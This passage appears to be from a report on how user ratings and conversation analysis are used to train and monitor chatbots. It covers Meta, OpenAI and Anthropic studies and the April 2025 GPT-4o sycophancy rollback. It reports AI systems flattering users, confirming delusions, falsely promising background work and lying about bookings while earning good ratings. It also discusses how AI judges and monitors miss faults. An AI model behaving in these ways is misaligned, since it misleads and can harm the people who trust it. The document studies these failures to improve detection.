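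Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the example answers may have carried people's taste for flattery into the smaller models, because more advanced models that had already been through preference training wrote many of those answers. The three models were also small, and the study did not test training on thumbs-up ratings from a live product. It is therefore weak evidence that such training is safe. It does suggest that a developer who never trains on ratings still needs to test for sycophancy.

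Meta found a similar effect with emojis. During one run of reinforcement learning, the company hid all emojis from the reward model, so the chatbot could not earn a higher score by using them. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying them from earlier in the conversation.

### The dispute over corrections in the chat

Users also give feedback in the conversation itself, for example by writing "you forgot to label the axis". Researchers disagree about whether such feedback can improve a model.

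Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chatbot conversations. They labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations and found that more than half of these turns contained feedback, most of it negative. Users rephrased the request, pointed out an error or asked for something that was missing. Praise was rare, and some users gave it because the chatbot had gone along with a request it should have refused, or to encourage it to break more of its rules.

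To test whether the complaints were useful, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the conversations, write two new answers to the user's original request. It wrote one with the old answer and the complaint in its input, and the other without them. A reward model then compared the two. In one of the collections, it preferred the answer based on the complaint in 48% of cases when its input included the complaint, but in only 19% when it did not. The drop makes sense, because an answer that responds to a later complaint can look odd when judged against the first request alone.

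Liu and colleagues also trained older, smaller models on the new answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, one model scored 6.86 after training on the answers based on complaints and 6.38 after training on the answers written from scratch. But on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, it scored 23.4 with the answers based on complaints and 28.0 with those written from scratch, compared with 26.0 before training on either set. The researchers concluded that feedback in conversations is too noisy to be a dependable training signal.

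Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the judges instead. They took 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, with answers from a strong OpenAI model. Another model then made four faulty versions of each answer, planting an error in a different way each time, such as by changing "only if true" to "only if false". It also wrote feedback explaining how to fix each of the 2,000 faulty answers. The researchers also collected 1,000 cases of real negative feedback from public conversations.

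Gemini 3 Flash, a large model, and Qwen3-8B, a small one, then each tried to improve every answer, once with the feedback and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted as the judge and checked whether each new answer resolved the issue. In a separate test, it chose the better of the two new answers. The last column of the table covers only the cases where the model fixed the issue with feedback and failed without it, so the judge should always have chosen the answer written with feedback.

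| Cases and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors, small model | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real feedback, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real feedback, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

In the remaining cases, the judge chose the unrepaired answer or called a tie. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think AI judges struggle to recognise errors they could not have fixed themselves. In a further test, Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's answers. It chose correctly in 88% of cases where it had been able to fix the error without help, but in 72% of cases where it had needed the feedback. The judges also seemed to give too much credit for better style. If this is right, Liu and colleagues' judge may have rejected many answers that were better.

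The results for planted errors are fairly convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong. The results for real feedback are much less convincing. When people checked a sample of 63 real cases, their verdicts on whether the issue was resolved agreed only weakly with the AI's. The kappa was 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. The increase from 70% to 89% therefore depends on AI verdicts that people often disagreed with.

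In the real cases, the AI checked whether the new answer did what the user asked, and users can be wrong. Suppose a chatbot correctly says that a medicine is unsafe in pregnancy and the user insists that it is safe. A new answer that agreed with the user would count as fixed, and a judge who preferred the original advice would count as mistaken. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore have been good decisions. The planted errors avoid this problem only because the feedback was written to be correct. Settling the dispute would require checking how often real users' complaints are right.

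Real feedback also often reflects one user's preferences. The researchers had seen cases such as a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then complained that it wasn't vegan. A developer who trained on such complaints might teach the model to give everyone vegan recipes. To filter them out, the researchers had a model decide which complaints should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question. It selected 47.9% of them. A person reviewed 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86%.

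Don-Yehiya and colleagues only asked models to revise individual answers. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but did not test it. Liu and colleagues did train models and got mixed results. AI judges scored those models too, so the same bias could have affected those results.

### Using ratings to monitor a chatbot

Even a developer that uses ratings only for monitoring can misread them, and the experiments suggest several ways in which this could happen.

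The overall thumbs-down rate can rise even when quality hasn't changed. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 2% of role-play responses and 10% of generated images. If images grow from 10% to 30% of responses and the rest are role-play, the overall rate rises from 2.8% to 4.4%. A developer should therefore compare ratings within each activity, including in an A/B test if the new version changes what people use the chatbot for.

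Reviewers should also read some of the conversations users praised. The booking chatbot's lies earned good ratings, so nobody would find them by reading complaints. Staff could search for conversations in which the booking tool returned an error but the user still pressed thumbs-up. They should also investigate a sudden jump in praise after an update as carefully as a jump in complaints.

If a developer trains on one kind of feedback, it should keep another kind for monitoring. For example, it could use thumbs-up ratings to select training data and keep written complaints out of training. The complaints would then be a more independent check on whether the new version is better. Meta's comparison of two win rates provided a similar check, as V12 looked excellent on one and poor on the other.

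Written comments are worth the extra effort for users. In a smaller test with planted errors, telling the small model only that its answer was wrong raised the share of answers it fixed from 49% to 60%. Naming the problem raised it to 66%, and explaining the solution raised it to 81%. An engineer who receives only a thumbs-down is in a similar position to the model that was told only that its answer was wrong.

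AI judges can help to sort complaints, but they should not be allowed to dismiss them. If a judge tends to miss errors it could not have fixed itself, it may throw out the reports that contain new information for the developer. Automatic detection also misses a lot of feedback before the sorting begins. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in whole conversations, it found only 36% of the turns that contained feedback, and 61% of the turns it flagged did contain some. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need to check this against conversations that people have labelled.

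None of this helps much when the user is happy with a harmful answer. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the people who became less willing to apologise thought they had received good advice. The friend or relative they had argued with had the most reason to complain, but had never seen the chat.

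## What analysis of real conversations finds that ratings miss

Most users never rate a conversation, but their implicit feedback, such as growing frustration, often shows how it went. No company has the staff to read millions of chats for such signs, and its own privacy rules may forbid it, so OpenAI and Anthropic have both used language models to read them. OpenAI's method looks for users whose mood gets worse, while Anthropic's looks for particular kinds of harm, whether or not the user minded.

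### Searching for conversations that turn sour

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes OpenAI's method. AI judges first search past ChatGPT conversations for those in which the user becomes more frustrated, anxious or discouraged, even if the user never complains. A judge then considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong in each conversation that might explain the change. This second step is needed because people also get upset while discussing a divorce or a failed exam, however well the chatbot behaves.

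If the judge finds a fault, it explains what went wrong, quotes the evidence and gives a severity score from 0 (no fault) to 7 (most severe). AI models then cluster similar faults and summarise each cluster, so staff can see which problems keep coming up.

OpenAI runs the analysis only on conversations from users whose settings allow the company to improve its models with their data. If people with sensitive problems opt out more often than others, the analysis will miss more of the conversations in which a bad answer could do the most damage.

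In one case the judges found, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the wording was ambiguous. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without checking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and complained that all their data was gone. A judge reading only the request and the code could easily have missed the fault, because the code did one of the two things the user might have meant.

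Another user had just felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake, using out-of-date sources. When the user questioned this several times, it kept replying that there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in their area. In a third case, a user waited for hours after ChatGPT said it would work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, though it could not do such work.

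All three users complained in the chat, but the judges found at least one case largely by luck. Someone asked ChatGPT to rewrite increasingly desperate messages asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation because the messages described the sender's distress, which it treated as a sign of the user's own mood. It might have missed a scammer who wrote cheerful messages.

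To check the method, OpenAI compared the faults that judges found in three of its models, without telling the judges what to expect. The judges found fewer false statements in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o but more problems with tone, which fits users' complaints that GPT-5 was less warm. They found GPT-5.1 more honest than GPT-5 and better at following instructions. The method can therefore detect real differences between models, but people already knew about these differences, so the check is weaker evidence that the method finds faults nobody suspected.

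Sheahan does not report how many of the upset users had also pressed thumbs-down, so it is hard to tell how much the method finds that ratings miss. It probably finds a lot, since users of the systems described earlier rated so few responses.

### How much a worsening mood tells the developer

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI has not published the underlying rates, but hypothetical rates can illustrate how useful a signal of this strength is.

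Suppose the mood worsens in 5% of 100,000 conversations, and these 5,000 are flagged for review. If 2% of them contain a violation, compared with 1% of the other 95,000, reviewers would find 100 violations and miss 950. Those 100 are nearly twice the 52 or so they would find by reading 5,000 conversations at random, but only about 9.5% of the total. The other 4,900 flagged conversations would contain no violation.

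The second judge, which checks each flagged conversation for a fault, can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it detects 80% of real violations and wrongly reports a violation in 2% of harmless conversations. Among the 5,000 flagged conversations, it reports 80 real violations and 98 false ones, so precision rises from 2% to 45%. Recall falls from 9.5% to 7.6%, because the judge misses some violations in the flagged conversations and doesn't check the unflagged ones.

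If the developer ran the second judge on all 100,000 conversations, the judge would find 840 of the 1,050 violations and raise about 1,980 false alarms, but it would have to process 20 times as many conversations. The mood flag therefore mainly saves computing, and a developer with a large enough budget could do without it.

The quality of the judge matters a lot. OpenAI tested three of its own models as judges on a mix of real conversations and ones in which people deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour. Human experts had labelled how serious the faults were. GPT-5 did best, followed by o3 and then o1, both at matching the experts' severity scores and at finding faults without raising false alarms. Judges that spent more effort thinking also scored severity somewhat more accurately. Sheahan concludes that o1, a leading model only a year earlier, was not capable enough for this work.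 All three models are now old, so current judges should do better.

These results do not show how many false alarms a judge would raise in ordinary use. OpenAI measured detection with the F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Faults were much more common in the test set than in ordinary traffic, which raises precision. If half the test conversations contained a violation, the invented judge above would have a precision of 98% and an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 30% and 0.43 on the 100,000 ordinary conversations. The test is good for ranking judges, but a developer should check precision again on real traffic.

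OpenAI uses mood to choose which conversations to examine. It does not train its models to improve mood, so it avoids the risks of using feedback as a reward.

### A week of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a user comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. Because a transcript rarely shows that this has happened, they mainly measured the potential for it, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

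To do this without reading people's chats, they used Clio, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) introduced at Anthropic. It uses AI models to summarise patterns across huge numbers of conversations, and staff see only the summaries.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left about 110,000 of the 1.5 million. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation for the three kinds of disempowerment and wrote short descriptions of what the user and the chatbot had done. Software converted each description into a list of numbers, giving similar descriptions similar numbers, and used these to sort the descriptions into groups. Finally, a language model summarised each group, using made-up quotes in place of users' real words.

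The table gives the rates of severe potential, as Anthropic rounded them in its own summary of the research.

| Kind of potential | What counts as severe | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions to Claude, in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

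These rates are low, but the researchers point out that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion.

Reality distortion came mostly from flattery and agreement. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were following them. Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches and chance meetings as proof. The users' theories became more elaborate over dozens of messages. In the other two categories, Claude told users that their partners were "toxic" and that they should leave, or wrote messages for users to send to someone they were dating, sometimes telling them how many hours to wait before sending.

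The problem was concentrated in a few topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Since software made up about 40% of all conversations, a developer who samples at random will mostly read chats on topics where the problem is rare. Sampling separately within each topic would work better.

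Sometimes the conversation also contained signs that the harm had happened. For reality distortion, the user might have cut off a friend because of a theory Claude had endorsed. For action distortion, the user had often sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The classifiers found such signs of reality distortion in about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.048%) and of action distortion in about 270 (0.018%), but none for value judgements. The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following advice never return to tell the chatbot.

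### How users rated these conversations

The researchers then ran the same classifiers on about 564,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment.

The pattern reversed for two of the three kinds when the conversation showed signs that the harm had happened. The share of thumbs-up was well below 79.8% when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. But it was still above 79.8% when users had come to believe something false and seemed to have acted on it, because most of them went on believing it and had no reason to complain.

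The method partly explains the low ratings for regretted actions. The classifier identified these cases largely by looking for expressions of regret, and people who wrote that they wished they had ignored Claude's advice were already likely to press thumbs-down. The result does show that ratings can pick up this harm when the user recognises it in time to give a rating. The result for value judgements is less certain because the researchers could not find a single clear example to check that classifier against, so the low ratings may belong to conversations with some other problem.

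The high ratings could also be partly an effect of timing. The share of ratings that were thumbs-up rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Conversations with potential for disempowerment also became more common, especially after May 2025. More of them came from months when ratings were higher overall, but the researchers compared them with a single average for the whole period. This could account for a gap of up to about four percentage points. Comparing conversations within the same month would settle this. The researchers did check for differences between topics and found the same pattern in each.

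A more basic difficulty is that potential harm is not actual harm, and some of these users may have received good advice. In a separate test with invented conversations, a user who is behind on work and hasn't eaten by 1 p.m. asks the chatbot to "just decide" for them. One answer tells them to eat, take a ten-minute break and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives much the same advice but adds that they know their own situation best. The researchers' AI grader counted only the first answer as disempowering, though many tired and hungry people would prefer it.

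That test used 360 such conversations to find out whether training would encourage disempowering answers. Claude wrote up to 32 answers to each one, and a preference model, which scores answers for use in training, ranked them. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking the top-ranked answer each time neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering answers by much. Such a reward signal may therefore be less risky than raw thumbs-up ratings, but it would not remove the problem.

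The rise in flagged conversations among rated ones is also hard to interpret. It was sharpest around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but continued gradually over several months. If Claude got better at coding, fewer people would have complained about broken code, and personal conversations would have made up a larger share of the ratings even if they hadn't changed. The rate of flagged conversations also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics cannot be the whole explanation. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback.

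### Harm that users welcome or never notice

Ratings and mood both depend on the user's reaction. For example, a man who believes that his colleagues are spying on him describes a few odd incidents, and the chatbot tells him that he is right. He feels relieved that somebody finally believes him, thanks the chatbot and presses thumbs-up. Staff who read only badly rated conversations will never see this one, and OpenAI's judges will skip it because his mood improved.

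Users also fail to react to errors they don't notice. In the earlier dosing example, a mother without the medicine box to hand would probably have thanked the chatbot, and her mood would have given no sign of a problem. A judge would have to work out the correct dose itself to catch the error.

Timing causes similar problems. A user may be delighted on Monday with a resignation letter the chatbot helped write, then regret sending it by Friday. Even if they tell the chatbot, they may do so in a new conversation, and a judge that reads each conversation separately will find a happy user in the first and have no obvious way to link it to the complaint in the second.

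*Who's in Charge?* avoids the first of these problems by looking for the harm itself. Its classifiers can flag the chat with the suspicious man regardless of what he thought of it, but someone has to define the harm beforehand. A classifier for disempowerment will not detect that ChatGPT keeps promising to work in the background, whereas OpenAI's method can find this problem even if nobody anticipated it, provided it annoys people. A developer therefore needs both approaches.

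The two approaches also share a weakness, because the Anthropic team developed its definitions partly by having a language model summarise conversations that users had rated. A kind of harm that appears mostly in unrated conversations might therefore be missing from those definitions.

AI judges can at least help estimate how much a monitor misses, which is hard for staff to do by hand. In the invented example above, the developer could run the second judge on 10,000 of the 95,000 conversations in which the mood did not worsen. These would contain 100 violations, and the judge would flag 80 of them, along with 198 conversations that contained no violation. The developer would then need to adjust the total of 278 flags for the judge's error rates, which it could estimate on conversations that users had agreed to share.

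### How far to trust the classifiers

The estimates in *Who's in Charge?* depend heavily on Claude Opus 4.5 rating conversations correctly. To check this, a person rated 50 English conversations on seven scales. Claude matched 74% of the 350 ratings exactly and was within one level on 96%. That is decent agreement on a subjective question, but one level can be the difference between "moderate" and "severe".

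A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a post announcing the research on the forum LessWrong, suspected that false positives alone could exceed a rate as low as 1 in 1,000. This is plausible. A rate of 0.076% means that Claude rated about 1,140 conversations as severe for reality distortion. It had examined about 110,000, so if it wrongly gave this rating to 1% of them, about 1,100 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A check on 50 conversations is far too small to rule out a 1% error rate.

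It is unlikely that nearly all the severe cases were mistakes, because the summaries describe specific and recognisable behaviour. But a language model wrote the summaries too, and the researchers noticed that they did not always match the conversations.

Other errors make the estimates too low. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the small screening model threw out about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated as moderate or severe for disempowerment. The rate of 0.076% is therefore a rough indication that the problem exists but is rare. The comparison between topics is more reliable, because errors of this size are unlikely to explain the large difference between relationships and software.

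AI judges may also share the blind spots of the chatbots they assess, as the earlier experiments with repaired answers suggested. In both companies' studies, the judges came from the same developer as the chatbot. A judge that wrongly treats a medicine as safe will probably approve an answer that recommends it.

Reviewing conversations one at a time also misses harm that builds up slowly. If a woman asks Claude every evening for a month whether her husband still loves her, each conversation might be rated as mild, but together they could show that she no longer trusts her own judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss such patterns. Tracking people across conversations would help, but it would also create a record of their private lives.

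Privacy protection also makes incident response harder. Staff can learn from a Clio summary that Claude is confirming people's delusions, but the summary doesn't include a conversation they can use to reproduce the fault. They would still need a user to report one, or they would have to write test conversations based on the summary.

### What outside researchers can study

Until 2026, outsiders studying such harms had to rely on the companies' own analyses or on public collections of chats. In the spring of that year, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies using Clio, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. The groups were a language technology lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab (a psychology lab at Oxford), and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Each study covered about 250,000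 conversations from April and May.

The researchers write a question, such as what type of guidance the user is asking for, and Claude answers it for every conversation. They receive only the resulting categories and the percentage of conversations in each, which is enough to measure how common a behaviour is or which topics it occurs in. An outside team could, for example, ask how often Claude discourages people from seeing a doctor, and could adapt the public classifier instructions from *Who's in Charge?*. However, the team could not read a conversation to check whether Claude had classified it correctly.

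This makes badly worded questions a serious problem. Anthropic's staff revise their questions many times over several weeks, but outside teams could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. The outside teams practised instead on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read themselves. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations.

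The samples also leave out many users. Anthropic says they included only people on its free and individual paid plans, and for Claude Code only those who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. A fault that mainly affects businesses would not show up in them.

Anthropic could review the findings for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse Claude, but it could not block results for being inconvenient. It altered or removed some categories that described how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones. These changes affected less than 5% of the conversations in each study. The company has published the aggregate data and is inviting other researchers to express interest. It has not yet decided how far to expand the programme, which was slow and expensive to run.

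Two early results suggest that a worsening mood does not always indicate a fault. The Stanford team found that friction between users and Claude was common but often productive, because it pushed people to explain what they wanted. The Oxford team found that people tended to push back when Claude refused a request or disagreed with them. A mood filter will therefore flag some conversations in which the chatbot was right to refuse or disagree.

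## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users heavily. The company explained the incident in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in the longer post-mortem of 2 May, cited in earlier sections. A New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

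OpenAI used user feedback to train the model, relied on it when deciding to launch, and then learned from it that the launch had gone wrong.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Over the weekend, staff monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was praising everything. In one example from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

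OpenAI found that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. According to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*, the model also endorsed harmful statements.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday 28 April, it began a full rollback to an earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Some people therefore probably used the faulty model until Tuesday, though with the new system prompt. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a five-day fault could reach many people.

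### Thumbs as a training reward

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better memory of past conversations and fresher data. It added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example of this kind of dilution, a woman asks ChatGPT whether her first novel is ready to send to publishers. A candid answer would say that the middle third drags, while a flattering one would call the book brilliant. The main reward is higher for the candid answer, but a model of users' ratings predicts more thumbs-up for the flattering one.

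| Answer | Main reward | Predicted thumbs | Total with main reward alone | Total with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

On the main reward alone, the candid answer scores 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.6. With 30% of the weight on thumbs ratings, the candid answer's total is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, and the flattering answer's is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. The candid answer still leads by 0.2 on the main reward, but that reward now counts for less. Even a lead of 0.01, repeated across thousands of prompts, pushes the model towards flattery.

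The candid answer stops scoring higher when thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings carry about 29% of the weight. At 25%, it would still lead by 0.70 to 0.675. A team could therefore raise the weight in small steps, see little wrong, and then get a different kind of model from one more step.

Dilution can also explain how changes that look fine separately cause trouble together. Suppose the developer gives thumbs a weight of only 0.2, so the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. Another team separately tests a second new signal at the same weight. If that signal happens to score both answers just as thumbs do, the candid answer wins again by the same margin. But if the developer adds both signals, the main reward has only 60% of the weight, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. OpenAI tested many of its adjustments independently before combining them. Neither of its accounts gives the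 real weights or indicates that the other changes were reward signals, so this example only shows that such an interaction is possible.

In an "early assessment", OpenAI wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the update concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

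OpenAI doesn't report in either of its accounts whether it retrained the same model without the thumbs signal and compared the two, which would be the most useful test. The explanation is still plausible, since Meta's researchers later found that users' thumbs-up ratings can teach a classifier to associate flattery with approval. But the thumbs signal is unlikely to be the only cause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, so the problem had started before this one.

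It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training was. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog about AI, was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using the ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. However, in its first account, OpenAI lists the ratings among the signals it generally uses to teach its models. It may have used them in a weaker or less direct way for earlier versions.

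### The decision to launch

OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions of the April update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they chose the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then ran A/B tests on them. A version that staff called HH stood out. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

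Before a launch, experienced staff also talk to the model at length to judge its behavior, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to launch the model, which had good test results but made some expert testers uneasy. It launched the model and later wrote that this was "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' vibe checks.

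The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three employees told the New York Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. But if managers knew about the channel, they overruled a correct diagnosis, which is worse than ignoring a vague feeling.

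OpenAI's internal records could settle this. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy, user retention and several other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs ratings, which HH's training had already rewarded. Whether users came back daily was a more independent measure, but people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

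An A/B test also compares whole versions, so it can't show which feature people liked. The engineers had been trying to improve science, coding and intuition as well, and users may have preferred HH for those improvements despite the compliments.

Some evidence suggests that people do not want unlimited flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Some of them first discussed the decision with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The ordinary chatbot already favoured whatever the person was leaning towards, and the researchers instructed another version to do so even more. People rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful (by 0.07 points) and less enjoyable (by 0.03 points).

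Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred a chatbot that took their side to one that disapproved of them, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly sycophantic chatbot with a very sycophantic one. People may like some validation but dislike a lot of it. The two studies also covered different situations, and someone who has just quarrelled with a sister may want more support than someone choosing between shares and bonds.

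### Why the offline evaluations missed it

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. Its offline evaluations covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. A model can improve in all of these areas and still be sycophantic, for example by praising bad business ideas.

The safety evaluations that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, such as someone who wants help with a crime. They were not designed to catch flattery, which mostly harms people with no bad intentions. OpenAI also tested high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, but a question about whether to resign tomorrow might not fall under any of them. It had tests for false statements and deception too, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

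OpenAI knew about the risk. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the Model Spec already discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on sycophancy tests was under way, and that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. So OpenAI lacked these tests because it had not prioritized them. OpenAI says this was partly because it had not made personal advice a primary focus, although far more people were using ChatGPT for it than a year earlier.

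A sycophancy test that scores only a model's first reply to each question might have missed much of the problem. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for agreement. In 94% of the failures, the response that an AI judge cited came after the model's first reply.

### What the complaints caught

Within about two days of the full rollout, user feedback had given OpenAI enough evidence to change the system prompt and decide on a rollback. No offline evaluation had found the fault, and the A/B test results had favored the update.

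Users liked HH in the A/B test and hated it a few days later, perhaps because an average can hide a dissatisfied minority. If 50 of 1,000 people in a test hate a new version and most of the others slightly prefer it, the average may still go up. The same share of 500 million weekly users is 25 million people, some of whom will post screenshots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. People may also enjoy compliments at first and tire of them within days. OpenAI's first account supports this second explanation, because in it the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

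The complaints were useful partly because the flattery was blatant. Anyone could see that a soggy cereal cafe was a bad idea, and a screenshot was enough to prove the fault. Users were also reacting to a sudden change, and they were much less effective at getting OpenAI to fix a fault that had developed more gradually.

OpenAI restored a version from late March that staff called GG, which was also one of the updates Altman called too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. The rollback removed the most obvious symptoms, but it returned hundreds of millions of people to a chatbot that OpenAI considered too flattering.

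Earlier warnings had reached OpenAI in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. These people were delighted with the chatbot, so they would probably have rated it very highly. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

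Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The reporters describe the harm as continuing through the spring and summer, so HH, which was live for only a few days, cannot account for most of it. The cases also do not show how often flattery was the cause, since some of these people may have become ill anyway.

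One could fairly call the incident a success for user complaints about a fault that users can see and dislike, because OpenAI withdrew the bad update in days. The emails in March were also feedback, but they led to no comparable response.

The episode could also be called a failure, because feedback helped to cause the fault and then contributed to the decision to launch. The second claim is better supported, since OpenAI admits that it launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, whereas its account of the cause is tentative. But much of the blame for the launch belongs to OpenAI's decision rather than the data. Its own staff had provided contrary evidence, and a short delay would have given them time to read more conversations and find out why the model felt wrong.

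### Which promised changes OpenAI has made

OpenAI promised changes to its testing, launch decisions and communication. Readers can partly check whether it made them by reading its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The most relevant are the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026.

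| Promise | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Confirmed for GPT-5 in August 2025. The contents list of the August 2026 card has no such test |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch, even when A/B tests look good | Partly confirmed. GPT-6 Astra faced alignment tests that could block its wider use inside OpenAI |
| Give testers' judgement more weight | Unconfirmed |
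| Sometimes run an "alpha" test with users who opt in | Unconfirmed |
| Tell users about small updates and their known limitations | Partly confirmed. The August 2026 card includes scores for updates made in May and June, and reports where the new models did worse |
| Give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback | Unconfirmed |
| Let users choose between personalities | Confirmed by November 2025 |

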